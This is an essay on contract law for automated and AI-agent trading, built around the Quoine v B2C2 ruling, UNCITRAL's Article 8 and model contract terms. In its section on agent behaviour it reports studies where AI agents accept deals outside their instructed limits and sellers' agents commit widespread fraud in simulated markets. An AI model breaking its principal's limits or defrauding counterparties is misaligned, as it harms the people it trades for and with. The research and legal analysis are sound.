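Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that constantly posts offers to buy and sell so that others have someone to trade with. A program posted Quoine's orders using prices it collected from other exchanges.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped posting orders. No error message appeared, because the setting for such messages was off. Over the next six days the exchange gradually ran out of orders.

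Quoine had lent ether to two traders, Pulsar and Yu Tomita. Its platform continually calculated what it would cost to buy the ether back at the prices then on offer, to check whether they could repay. By the night of 19 April, so few orders were left that the traders failed this check, and the platform automatically began buying ether for them at the best available price.

The seller was B2C2, another trading company. Its software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange, and it needed at least one price to start from. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had therefore programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case the exchange ran out of orders. The market rate was about 0.04.

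B2C2's orders at around this fallback price were soon the cheapest left, and the platform accepted them. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, when the market price would have been about 12 bitcoin. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the platform committed it to paying about 3,000.

At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement that made a filled order "irreversible".

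Quoine's main defence was that Pulsar and Tomita had bought the ether by mistake. It also pointed to a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". All five judges held that this statement had not become part of the agreement, because Quoine had posted it without telling users that it changed the terms.

### Why B2C2 won

Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. They found that the two traders, Pulsar and Tomita, had wrongly assumed that the platform would not fail, or that something would stop the trading if it did, but had made no mistake about a term of the trades. Both programs had worked as designed, one offering ether at the fallback price and the other buying at the best price available.

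At common law, a contract remains binding despite one side's mistake about the circumstances of the deal, even if the other side knows of the mistake. The majority cited a 2008 English case about a claim for delay in unloading a ship. The claimant's employee settled the claim for too little because he had the wrong date for when unloading finished. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding.

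The distinction is awkward to apply to AI agents. If the pump agent drops a zero, the supplier is mistaken about the price, which is a term. But if the agent offers 40 euros because it wrongly concludes that the pumps are obsolete, it has offered the price it chose, and the mistake is in its reason for choosing it. A court following the majority might hold the supplier to that price, even if the buyer knew the reason was false. The supplier could argue that the programs in Singapore did what their designers intended, whereas an agent that invents facts has malfunctioned.

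The majority then considered what B2C2 knew, in case there had been a relevant mistake after all. B2C2's software was deterministic and did only what it was built to do, so the judges looked to the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he set the fallback price, that only a mistaken trader would ever agree to it, and whether he was trying to profit from such errors.

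The majority found that he was not. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in extreme conditions, and that he had never seen a real possibility that anyone would trade at that price. The majority said he would have had to predict a "perfect storm of events" to foresee what happened.

The programmer's later knowledge and the knowledge of whoever is running the software can also count, but only until the contract is made. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that Quoine's orders were running out by accident, and had left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 might have lost. But the email at 6.15 showed only what he thought after the trades.

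Quoine had asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the trades, aware of market conditions. The majority called this "wholly artificial". Both sides had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a chance to review the terms before a trade, and neither had bargained for the right to do so.

### Lord Mance's dissent and the scholarly criticism

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term in the strict sense, but he thought equity could deal with other, equally fundamental mistakes. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have attributed these trades to anything but a major error, and B2C2's own email made it obvious that none could.

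Lord Mance objected that the majority's test leaves out the state of the market, which is usually central to such cases. A buyer quoted a price per pound instead of per piece can compare it with the going rate that day. Boonen had programmed his software by June 2016, when there were no such trades. He could have known of the mistake only by predicting these particular trades, or by believing that *every* trade at that price would be a mistake. Lord Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought courts should not let software displace the ordinary inquiry in this way.

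Quoine's carelessness mattered less to him, since a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same thing. Reversing the trades would only deprive B2C2 of a windfall. B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges, but nobody argued that this should prevent the reversal.

Lord Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 recognised the error within hours and had given up only 12 bitcoin's worth of ether. The majority's concern for certainty is more persuasive in everyday trading, where a losing trader could easily blame a system error. The resales also show how quickly software can involve third parties, but under Lord Mance's approach a court can refuse to undo a trade if an innocent buyer would suffer.

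Legal scholars had already criticised the trial judge for looking to the programmer's knowledge. In a passage the majority quotes, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik pointed out that a business contracting through software is unaware of each contract as it is made, so it cannot know then that the other side is mistaken. If the doctrine of mistake required such knowledge, it would never apply against that business. Low and Mik thought it just as unrealistic to expect the programmer to have known of a mistake that had not yet happened.

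Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer noticed the same mismatch in timing. They suggested it might be enough that the programmer had intended such mistakes not to happen, as long as the code had not changed in a way that contradicted that intention.

The majority answered that programmers need to foresee only the type of mistake, not its details. This addresses the case of a programmer who sets out to exploit other people's errors, but it is much less helpful when the programmer never thought about them.

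Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, agrees with the outcome but argues that the Singapore courts were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. Dhanoa suggests first asking whether the party using automated contracts had assumed the risk of what happened, a question taken from the American Restatement. The answer might differ between Quoine, which had forgotten to update its own program, and its two customers, who had not.

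### When nobody wrote the rule

To show how literally ordinary software follows instructions, Dhanoa describes a programmer whose spouse says, "Pick up a loaf of bread. If they have eggs, pick up a dozen." The programmer comes home with thirteen loaves because the shop had eggs. Anyone can trace that result to the wording of the instruction. Similarly, Boonen could explain to a court why he had chosen 10 bitcoin.

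Suppose the pump buyer tells an AI agent to restock at the best price it can find. The supplier's agent quotes 40 euros, a tenth of the usual price, and the buyer's agent accepts. Engineers trained the model, another company may have built the purchasing product, and an employee of the buyer wrote the instruction. None of them wrote a rule for accepting pumps at that price, and the engineers have probably never heard of these pumps.

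A court that applied the programmer test literally would nearly always find that nobody knew of the mistake. The buyer would then keep a bargain that it would have lost if a human clerk had spotted the same mistake. Buyers could therefore improve their legal position by replacing clerks with software.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's reasoning depends on the software being deterministic, and the court did not have to decide whose knowledge counts when it isn't. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

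One substitute for the programmer's knowledge is what the deployer knew when setting the task. This works well against a buyer who tells an agent to look for misplaced decimal points and order before the seller notices. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace in which AI agents trade for their users, includes a condition with a roughly similar instruction, in which users tell their agents to exploit other traders. But most deployers just ask for a good price, which doesn't show whether they knew of any mistake. A signed mandate would rarely help, because it typically sets a maximum price, and here the price is too low.

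A court could also consider what a person learned after the contract was made. If the buyer's manager sees the order on Monday morning and realises what happened, and the supplier objects before anyone has shipped or resold anything, undoing the sale costs the buyer little. But the buyer can't be sure it has a binding contract until somebody has looked at the order. This approach also discourages honesty, because lawyers would soon tell companies not to report errors if doing so could cost them large sums. B2C2 helped Quoine by promptly reporting the breakdown, and its email became the best evidence against B2C2.

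Lord Mance's reasonable trader test avoids some of this because it doesn't depend on what anyone wrote down. The court imagines a competent person seeing the trade and the market. It can do this without knowing how the software works, so the test suits an AI agent as well as a fixed program. The test also resembles the approach in the German flight-booking case, where the court read a message to a booking system as a human addressee would have understood it.

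This could treat buyers who use software more harshly than buyers who don't. Under Singapore's common law rule, a human buyer who honestly misses an obvious error can keep the bargain, but a buyer using software might lose it because a hypothetical trader would have noticed the error. Lord Mance partly avoided this problem by finding that B2C2 itself would have recognised the error. He left open the case where B2C2 should have recognised it but would not have.

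For the pumps, the court could again imagine the employee who would have handled the order without the software, since the supplier would then have dealt with someone of that employee's experience.

### A warning in the agent's log

Suppose the buyer's agent writes in its log, "400 everywhere else, 40 here, probably a decimal error," and then orders 100 pumps. Nobody at the buyer's company reads the log until the supplier refuses to ship.

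If a human purchasing clerk had written that note, the buyer would almost certainly be treated as knowing of the mistake. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) explains that the law treats a principal as knowing certain facts the agent knows when it decides the principal's rights against outsiders the agent deals with. One of the six printer buyers in the Digilandmall case was in this position because his brother, who knew about the pricing error, ordered for him while he slept.

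DeMott regards AI agents as tools, but her 2026 article on AI and agency law considers what would follow if the law treated them as agents. According to Mik, the law would then treat the deployer as knowing all the material information that was available to the AI or that it processed or inferred, and perhaps even what it could reasonably have inferred. DeMott sees an advantage in this, because outsiders usually struggle to prove what a company knew. Imputing the AI's knowledge to the deployer could "simplify litigation" and reduce the legal effects of the AI's opacity.

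Mik doubts that the doctrine can be transferred so easily. It was developed for knowledge in human brains, whereas a model's "knowledge" is spread across its weights, the numbers set during training, and is hard to extract. Whether software can know anything is also debatable.

Gervais and Nay would probably be less troubled by that last point. They argue that legal intent has always been more than a description of someone's mental state, and that courts routinely infer or impute it for practical purposes. Courts could treat knowledge the same way, but they would still have to decide how much to impute.

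Mik's doubts are strongest about information a model absorbed in training. The training data may have included a years-old web page listing the normal price of this pump, without that price affecting the purchase. A log entry is easier to deal with because it was written before the order, the buyer has it, and a court can read it without deciding whether the agent understood it. A narrower rule could therefore treat the deployer as knowing only what its agent recorded or looked up for the disputed transaction.

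A log made at the time is also better evidence than an explanation the agent writes afterwards, though it isn't conclusive. The remark about a decimal error may not have influenced the order. And if the agent writes "possible error" beside every generous discount, the remark proves little about this one. The supplier would want to show how often the agent made such remarks and how often they were right.

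The wording of an entry matters as well. "This is cheap" describes a bargain, while "this is probably a decimal error" describes a mistake. Somebody has to interpret the entries that fall in between. *BazaarBench* uses an AI model to check agents' messages and recorded reasoning for safety failures against written criteria. A court might find such a tool useful for sorting thousands of entries, but it would still need to read the important ones itself.

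Under the majority's test in Quoine, the log might not help the supplier, because no person knew what was in it when the agent placed the order. The supplier would have a better case if a manager had seen similar entries before and deliberately stopped reading them, since wilful blindness counts as actual knowledge. Being too busy to check the logs would not be enough.

Relying heavily on logs would also encourage deployers to keep as few as possible, much as Singapore's test discourages human buyers from looking up the normal price. A court using Lord Mance's approach could find for the supplier without any log. The log entry would then mainly be evidence of market conditions that night, such as other sellers charging 400.

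### What AI agents do when they trade with each other

These legal proposals rest on assumptions about how AI agents behave, such as that an agent given the right price will detect a wrong one. Recent experiments suggest that agents often fail to do this.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. The buyer's agent had a budget and knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost. Both had instructions to reject any deal outside their limits, but some accepted such deals anyway:

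| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These models are old, and the experiment deliberately included difficult cases in which the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost. Even so, a business making 12,000 sales at the lowest rate in the table would lose money on about 37 of them. These agents broke clear instructions, so a deployer's instructions are incomplete evidence of what an agent will accept.

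Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers' agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, even though that price was in their instructions. Often the agent had revealed its budget, the seller had raised its price to match, and the agent had accepted without objecting. A court that assumed an agent had noticed everything it processed would have to conclude that these agents knowingly overpaid, when more plausibly they failed to compare the two prices.

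*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found a related weakness in GPT-5.1 by simulating markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic often does. The buyers' agents mostly went by price and did not use the sellers' profit margins to identify which sellers had a reason to cheat. In repeated dealings, the sellers' agents got away with widespread fraud. This is a reason against treating a deployer as knowing whatever its AI agent could reasonably have inferred, since the agent may be poor at those inferences.

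In financial trading, by contrast, AI agents can be quite capable of spotting a price that is out of line. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) put agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite into a simulated market alongside traders who placed random orders. As the share of AI agents grew, the price stayed closer to the asset's underlying value, because the agents recognised when the two differed and traded on the difference. But the purpose of this kind of trading is to buy underpriced assets, so it would be wrong to infer from such a purchase that the agent had spotted someone else's mistake.

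How fast an agent accepts is also poor evidence of what it noticed. The Singapore courts took the printer buyers' haste as a sign that they knew of the error, but AI agents accept ordinary deals quickly too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated markets for restaurant meals and contractors' services, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. It tested versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as smaller open models. The customers' agents had instructions to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's needs.

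The agents usually chose the first proposal they received and rarely chose the third. Responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias when dealing with contractors, choosing the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were taking the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers.

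Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers, minus what they paid, fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

An agent that orders pumps within a second of receiving a quote for 40 euros may respond that quickly to every quote. So the supplier would need other evidence, such as the agent's log, that the buyer's side recognised the price was a mistake.

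Lord Mance's approach depends on an odd price standing out. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), AI agents traded in a type of auction that economists have long studied with people. Prices stayed much more spread out than among humans in every round. If AI-run markets generally behave like this, a moderately strange price will be weaker evidence of a mistake. A price at 250 times the market rate would still be hard to explain as anything but a mistake.

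Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows similar variation with real goods. In December 2025 the company let Claude models trade belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees, who each had 100 dollars to spend. The models first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated without asking anyone to approve a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and people carried out the deals from one of them. In that version, all the agents used Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

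In two of the other versions, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus was selling and 38 when Haiku was. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for 2.68 dollars more on average and bought it for 2.45 less. Both differences are substantial given the median price of 12 dollars. A low price in such a market may simply mean that the seller had a weaker agent.

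Telling the agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices they obtained once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. This is another reason not to rely too heavily on the deployer's instructions when deciding what the deployer expected or intended.

The participants also saw the results afterwards, so the experiment gives some idea of what a person learns by checking later. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

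Anthropic, Bansal and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether an agent would catch a planted misprint such as 40 for 400. A manager reading Monday's orders might well spot an error of that size, but would probably see nothing unusual if the supplier's agent had mistakenly taken 10 per cent off the price.

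## Legal rules written for unexpected automated output

Lord Mance's dissent in Quoine did not persuade his fellow judges, but it inspired Article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting, as delegates recalled in a debate reported by UNCITRAL (2024). Article 7 makes the pump agent's quote the supplier's own, even if the quote surprised everyone there. Article 8 then takes away the buyer's right to rely on it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, if two conditions hold:

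1. The supplier "could not reasonably have expected the action".
2. The buyer knew, or "could reasonably be expected to have known", that the supplier did not expect it.

The "action" is the output that a party wants to rely on, such as a quote, not the calculations behind it. A buyer who is not allowed to rely on the quote cannot use it to show that a contract exists or that the contract sets a particular price.

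### What counts as unexpected

UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) gives "unexpected" a wide meaning. Output can be unexpected because of a programming error, a transmission error or interference by an outsider. It can also be unexpected when the system works exactly as designed. This matters for AI agents because it is often hard to trace their unexpected output to a bug.

The first condition is objective. It depends on what the supplier could reasonably have expected when the agent sent the quote, regardless of what anyone there actually thought. The guide lists the nature and purpose of the contract, the type of transaction, trade usages and the parties' earlier dealings as possible factors. Information the supplier had about its system's design and operation may also count, though the supplier might not have understood it well enough for it to be decisive. An earlier draft mentioned such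 information in the article itself, but the delegates removed the reference.

They also discussed how large the surprise must be. One suggestion was to ask what the parties might reasonably "foresee", and another was to require a significant deviation from what they expected, but the text includes neither. The guide records the view that an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action from the outset. On that view, a supplier whose agent rounded 400 euros down to 399 couldn't invoke Article 8.

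The second condition covers both actual and constructive knowledge, so it reaches further than the Singapore courts' common-law rule on mistaken prices. It is met if a reasonable person in the buyer's situation would have known that the supplier did not expect to sell at this price, even if the buyer didn't know what went wrong inside the software.

Article 8 does not assign the burden of proof or create any presumptions. National law therefore determines what happens when the logs don't show why the system gave the quote and the buyer left no record of what they thought. A court would probably ask the supplier to prove both conditions, since the supplier wants to get out of the deal, but another country's courts could divide the burden differently.

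The article also sets no deadline for objecting, and it only stops the other party from relying on the output. Suppose a manufacturer's agent agrees to pay an absurdly high price for copper. Read literally, the article would let the manufacturer wait to see whether the market price rises to that level, then either keep the contract or disown it. A court might prevent this through the Model Law's general reference to good faith, or through national rules on delay.

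### Why states may leave it out

Some delegates wanted to delete Article 8. They thought it unworkable and feared that it would upset basic principles of contract law. They also pointed out that businesses usually deal with surprises in a framework agreement, a standing contract that governs their later transactions. Others thought the rule would give people more confidence in automated systems. As a compromise, the delegates put the whole article in square brackets to mark it as optional, because various legal systems do not accept its principle.

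The guide acknowledges a further difficulty. The Model Law generally tries to apply the same contract law whether a person or a machine sends the message, but Article 8 applies only to machines. If Singapore enacted it, a buyer who honestly but carelessly missed a pricing error could keep the bargain if a clerk had typed 40 euros, but might lose it if an AI agent had written the same figure. It is hard to see why the buyer's position should depend on which of them wrote it, particularly if the buyer couldn't tell. The difference would be much smaller in the United States, where a clerk's employer can already cancel if the buyer had reason to know of the mistake.

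### The two conditions applied to the pumps

If the agent quotes 40 euros, a supplier that tested it and never saw it quote far below the list price could probably satisfy the first condition. The outcome then depends on whether the buyer had reason to doubt the price. A wholesaler who has paid 400 for years should have known that the supplier didn't expect to sell at a tenth of that, and so cannot rely on the quote. Article 8 does not stop a first-time buyer who had no reason to doubt the price from holding the supplier to it. The article leaves other remedies in place, so a German supplier could still cancel the contract for mistake if it paid for the buyer's lorry.

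Article 8 is unlikely to help the supplier if the price is 360 euros. If the agent had permission to negotiate, the supplier could have expected a 10 per cent discount. If the supplier had forbidden all discounts, the price might have surprised it, but hardly any buyer would have known that.

The buyer may also be using an AI agent. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) notes that automated systems can process far more data than people can, which might affect what their users "know". The drafters later considered a separate rule for determining a party's state of mind from the system's design and how the party put it into operation, but they dropped it and left the question to the courts. Establishing what such a buyer knew is less of a problem here than it was in Quoine, because the second condition also covers what the buyer ought to have known. A court can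 therefore ask what a reasonable person in the buyer's situation would have known, without finding anyone who had read the quote.

### Can anyone still be surprised by an AI error?

A buyer can respond to the first condition by arguing that the supplier could reasonably have expected errors, because everyone knows that AI agents make things up and the supplier used one anyway. If this argument succeeds, no deployer of an AI agent can use Article 8.

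Whether it works depends on what "the action" means. Suppose the pump agent drops a zero from one quote in 10,000, at random, and sends 12,000 quotes a month. The chance that at least one customer gets a price with a missing zero in a given month is about 70 per cent, but the chance that this buyer's quote has the error is 0.01 per cent. The supplier should therefore have expected the action if it means dropping a zero from some quote, but not if it means dropping one from this buyer's quote.

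The wording favours the narrower reading, under which the action is the particular output. The guide refers to the circumstances of "the particular action at the time that it is carried out". It also explains that Article 8 focuses mainly on non-deterministic AI systems, which are distinguished by their unpredictability. If general unpredictability defeated the first condition, the article would be useless for the systems it was mainly written for. The second condition refers to the same action, and it would make little sense to ask whether the buyer knew that the supplier didn't expect errors in general.

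But if a court takes the narrow reading too literally, the first condition excludes no supplier. No supplier expects its agent to quote 40 euros to a particular customer on a particular day, even if the agent had dropped zeros twice in the previous few days and nobody had fixed it. A sensible court would probably ask about the kind of error, its size and the setting. A supplier that had received two complaints about missing zeros could reasonably have expected the error to recur, while one that had read only the software company's general warning that "output may be inaccurate" would be in a better position.

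It also matters whether the supplier could have discovered the problem. Otherwise the article would give suppliers a reason not to test their agents, since a test that revealed missing zeros would defeat the defence. Because the condition is worded objectively, a court can find that a reasonable supplier would have run some tests. For the same reason, a supplier shouldn't lose the defence merely because it measured a very low error rate and then added a check that failed on this occasion.

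A fairly generous reading of the first condition does not harm honest, careful buyers, because the second condition already protects them. There is also little reason to read it strictly to protect a buyer who knew that 40 was wrong. The hard case is when both sides were careless, because the buyer should have noticed the error and the supplier should have fixed its agent. Article 8 as written then favours the buyer, since the supplier must satisfy both conditions to escape. That seems defensible when the supplier had ignored repeated complaints and the buyer had overlooked one price on a long order.

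### Not yet law anywhere

No state appears to have enacted Article 8. *From Code to Consent* (Kern, 2026) found no national adoption of the Model Law to study. Kern supports adoption but warns that the optional articles could lead to uneven results. The United Arab Emirates has its own law, which, in Kern's account, gives legal capacity to "modern technological means" and holds the business owner liable for what they do. Two countries could therefore both accept contracts made by AI, but one could treat an unexpected contract as invalid and the other as binding.

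The article is still under discussion at the United Nations. In May 2026 the commission's staff published a draft that combines its texts on electronic commerce and reproduces Article 8 (UNCITRAL, 2026). State delegations at the commission's 2026 session supported continuing that work, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL*.

Businesses can adopt these rules by contract before their legislatures act. Kern suggests either adding a clause to a framework agreement that applies the Model Law to any automated system used under it, or copying the relevant articles, including Article 8, into the agreement. Copying them seems safer, because a general reference could start an argument about whether the parties meant to include an optional article.

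### Terms the parties agree in advance

The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules for legislators and others, adopted its *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* in 2025. These cover both the contract under which a consumer obtains an assistant and the effects of using it to make other contracts. The UN Model Law leaves out the contract for the assistant itself. A consumer whose assistant orders the wrong washing machine may well have a better complaint against the assistant's supplier than against the shop, so it helps to deal with both in one text. But this makes the rules longer and more ambitious, and a legislature has to fit them into its existing consumer law.

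For businesses, the institute is working with UNCITRAL on terms to put into framework agreements or the rules of an online platform. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved. Its drafters, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, call the definition of an unexpected outcome one of the most challenging parts of automated contracting. They offer three:

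- *The contract's limits.* An outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. If the pump companies agreed that the agent may quote between 300 and 500 euros, 40 is unexpected and 360 is not.
- *Reasonable expectations.* An outcome is unexpected if it was not reasonable for the parties to expect it, given the nature of the system and its permitted uses. This brings back the argument about whether anyone can be surprised by an AI error.
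- *The user's settings.* An outcome is unexpected if it departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. If the contract let the supplier set its own minimum price and it chose 380, a quote of 360 would be unexpected, even if the buyer couldn't see the setting.

The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. In the simplest version, the company using the system is not bound by it. In another, the company must object promptly, and both sides then review what happened and may agree to undo it. That version suits companies that want to keep trading with each other, but it gives the supplier little protection if the buyer insists on pumps at 40 euros. The other two versions release the company from the outcome but require it to give prompt notice. One expressly lets the company accept the outcome instead, and the other expressly keeps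 it bound if its notice is missing or late. The last version best addresses the case of the manufacturer waiting on the copper market.

Agreed limits are much easier to apply than Article 8. The buyer's software can compare a quote with the range of 300 to 500 euros and stop before ordering, and a court doesn't need to work out what anyone expected. But the definitions don't depend on whether the buyer knew or should have known that something was wrong. Under the user's-settings definition in particular, an honest buyer could lose a bargain that looked ordinary, as well as the cost of the lorry, unless the contract provides for compensation.

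The terms also bind only those who have agreed to them. That works for regular trading partners and users of one platform, but not for a stranger who contacts the supplier through its website. Kern adds that small businesses may struggle to negotiate good terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner accept that consumer contracts would need adjustments because of the rules on unfair terms.

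### When a person makes the error

Older statutes deal with the reverse situation, in which a person makes a mistake while dealing with a machine. Article 14 of the 2005 UN electronic communications convention, which Kern says 20 countries have ratified, applies when someone makes an input error and the other side's system gives them no chance to correct it. Suppose a buyer types 1,000 pumps instead of 100 and the supplier's order page has no confirmation step. The buyer may withdraw the part of the message that contains the error if they notify the supplier as soon as possible after learning of it and have not used the pumps or received any material benefit from them.

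Section 10 of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a similar rule for individuals. It also requires the individual to take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the other side asks. The parties cannot contract out of this protection.

Section 10 also covers companies that have agreed on a procedure to detect transmission errors, such as having the buyer's system repeat each price back. Suppose the supplier sends a price of 400 and it arrives as 40. If the supplier followed the procedure and the buyer didn't, and following it would have revealed the error, the supplier may avoid the effect of the erroneous message.

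These rules are easier to apply than an open standard because they depend mostly on things that leave a trace, such as a confirmation screen or a notice. Under the rules on input errors, it doesn't matter whether the supplier knew that 1,000 was wrong. These rules also give businesses a reason to build in a correction step. An AI agent can do this naturally by writing, "That's 1,000 pumps for 400,000 euros in total. Is that right?"

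The weakness of these rules is their narrow scope. When the supplier's agent misquotes a price by itself, the supplier cannot rely on Article 14 because no person has made an input error. Neither can a buyer whose AI agent orders 1,000 pumps instead of 100, though a person who made the same mistake could withdraw the incorrect input. Section 10 leaves errors outside its two special rules to the parties' contract and other law, including the law of mistake. Article 8 was meant to complement Article 14 by dealing with unexpected output rather than human input.

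### Fixed percentages on the stock exchange

US stock exchanges go furthest in replacing judgment with numbers. Under their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades, an exchange can cancel a trade if its price differs too much from a reference price, usually that of the last trade before it. A party normally has to request a review within 30 minutes. The standard bands date from 2009:

| Reference price | Minimum difference in regular hours | Minimum difference before and after regular hours |
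|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |

A trader can tell within seconds whether a trade is at risk, without knowing who was on the other side or what they were thinking. That matters because the trader may want to resell the shares or hedge the position almost immediately.

In the crash of 6 May 2010, prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, and shares in some large companies sold for a cent. The exchanges had set no threshold in advance for cancelling such trades. Afterwards, they decided to cancel trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those just before the worst of the fall, a cutoff that nobody buying during the crash could have known. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Later that year, the exchanges set thresholds for events affecting many shares at once.

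Since 2022 the exchanges have relied less on cancellation during regular hours, because a separate system called Limit Up-Limit Down prevents most such trades. For most large companies' shares, it normally blocks trades more than 5 per cent away from the average price over the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares. A minimum price in the pump supplier's order system works in a similar way.

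If Quoine's user agreement had allowed it to cancel trades priced more than a stated percentage away from the market price, Quoine could have cancelled B2C2's trades without proving what anyone knew. Article 8 would not prevent such a rule, since it expressly preserves the parties' own agreements.

Fixed percentages work less well where people negotiate prices. The 3 per cent band would cancel even the sale of pumps at 360 euros. Most goods also have no official last price. In the Singapore printer case, two related companies' normal prices for the same model differed by more than 10 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent would have cancelled the sale of the printers at 66 dollars and allowed that normal difference, but a buyer who knew that a price was 45 per cent too low by mistake could still have kept the bargain.

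## Which anomalies should put a recipient on notice

Where no fixed percentage separates a bargain from a mistake, recipients have to judge whether something is wrong. A recipient is on notice if the facts would make a reasonable person doubt the message and either ask about it or refrain from relying on it. The pump buyer might have reason to doubt the quote because AI agents sometimes invent figures, as most people have heard by now, and because this one quoted 40 euros for a pump that normally costs 400.

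### General awareness and specific signs

Knowing that AI agents make mistakes is general awareness. It applies equally to every message, like a blanket warning that answers may be wrong, so it doesn't suggest an error in this quote. A price of 40 euros is a specific sign because it gives the buyer a reason to question this message in particular.

If knowing that an AI was answering were enough to put a recipient on notice, nobody could reasonably rely on anything an AI agent wrote. Asking the agent to confirm its answer wouldn't help, since an AI would be giving the confirmation too. The supplier could also keep the sales that turned out well and escape the rest by pointing out that the buyer knew an AI was answering, a choice that no human seller has.

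American courts drew a similar line in a trademark case about counterfeit jewellery on eBay. Tiffany argued that eBay knew sellers were offering fakes and should have screened their listings. eBay removed listings that Tiffany reported but refused to screen in advance. The trial court held that "generalized knowledge" did not oblige eBay to act (*Tiffany (NJ) Inc. et al v eBay Inc*, Justia, 2008). The appeal court agreed that a duty to act required some knowledge of which particular listings were infringing, according to FindLaw's summary (2010).

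The comparison is limited because Tiffany wanted eBay to police a huge number of other people's listings, while the pump buyer has one quote to consider and can ask about it in a single line. It therefore seems fair to expect the buyer to react to weaker evidence than eBay had to, as long as the evidence concerns this quote.

Some knowledge falls in between. A buyer who heard last week that this supplier's agent had dropped a zero from another customer's quote knows about the kind of error to look for, though not that it has happened again. That should make the buyer look harder at a low price. It gives no reason to doubt what the agent wrote about delivery. (Article 8 of the UN Model Law raises the same issue for the supplier, who must not have expected the error.)

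### How likely a mistake is

General awareness still matters, because a strange price is more suspicious when it comes from a source that often gets prices wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. It needs three numbers:

- *p* is the share of the agent's offers that are mistaken.
- *a* is the chance that a mistaken offer shows this price.
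- *b* is the chance that a genuine offer shows this price.

The probability that the offer is a mistake is then

P = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The fraction is the share of offers at this price that are mistaken. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Quote | p | a | b | Probability of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | 0.1% | 20% | 0.05% | 29% |
| 40 euros | 2% | 20% | 0.05% | 89% |
| 360 euros | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0.5% |

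To put the second row in whole numbers, suppose the agent makes 100,000 offers, of which 2,000 are mistaken. A fifth of the mistaken offers, or 400, show a price of 40 euros. Among the 98,000 genuine offers, 49 show the same price because the supplier is selling that cheaply. So of the 449 offers a buyer might see at 40 euros, 400 are mistakes.

A price of 360 euros, a 10 per cent discount, lowers the buyer's estimate of the chance of a mistake from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because discounts of that size are far more common in genuine offers than in mistaken ones.

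Nobody outside the supplier's business is likely to know *p*. The closest measurement may be the rate of below-cost sales, which Zhu and colleagues found to range from under 1 to almost 8 per cent, but an offer can be mistaken without being below cost.

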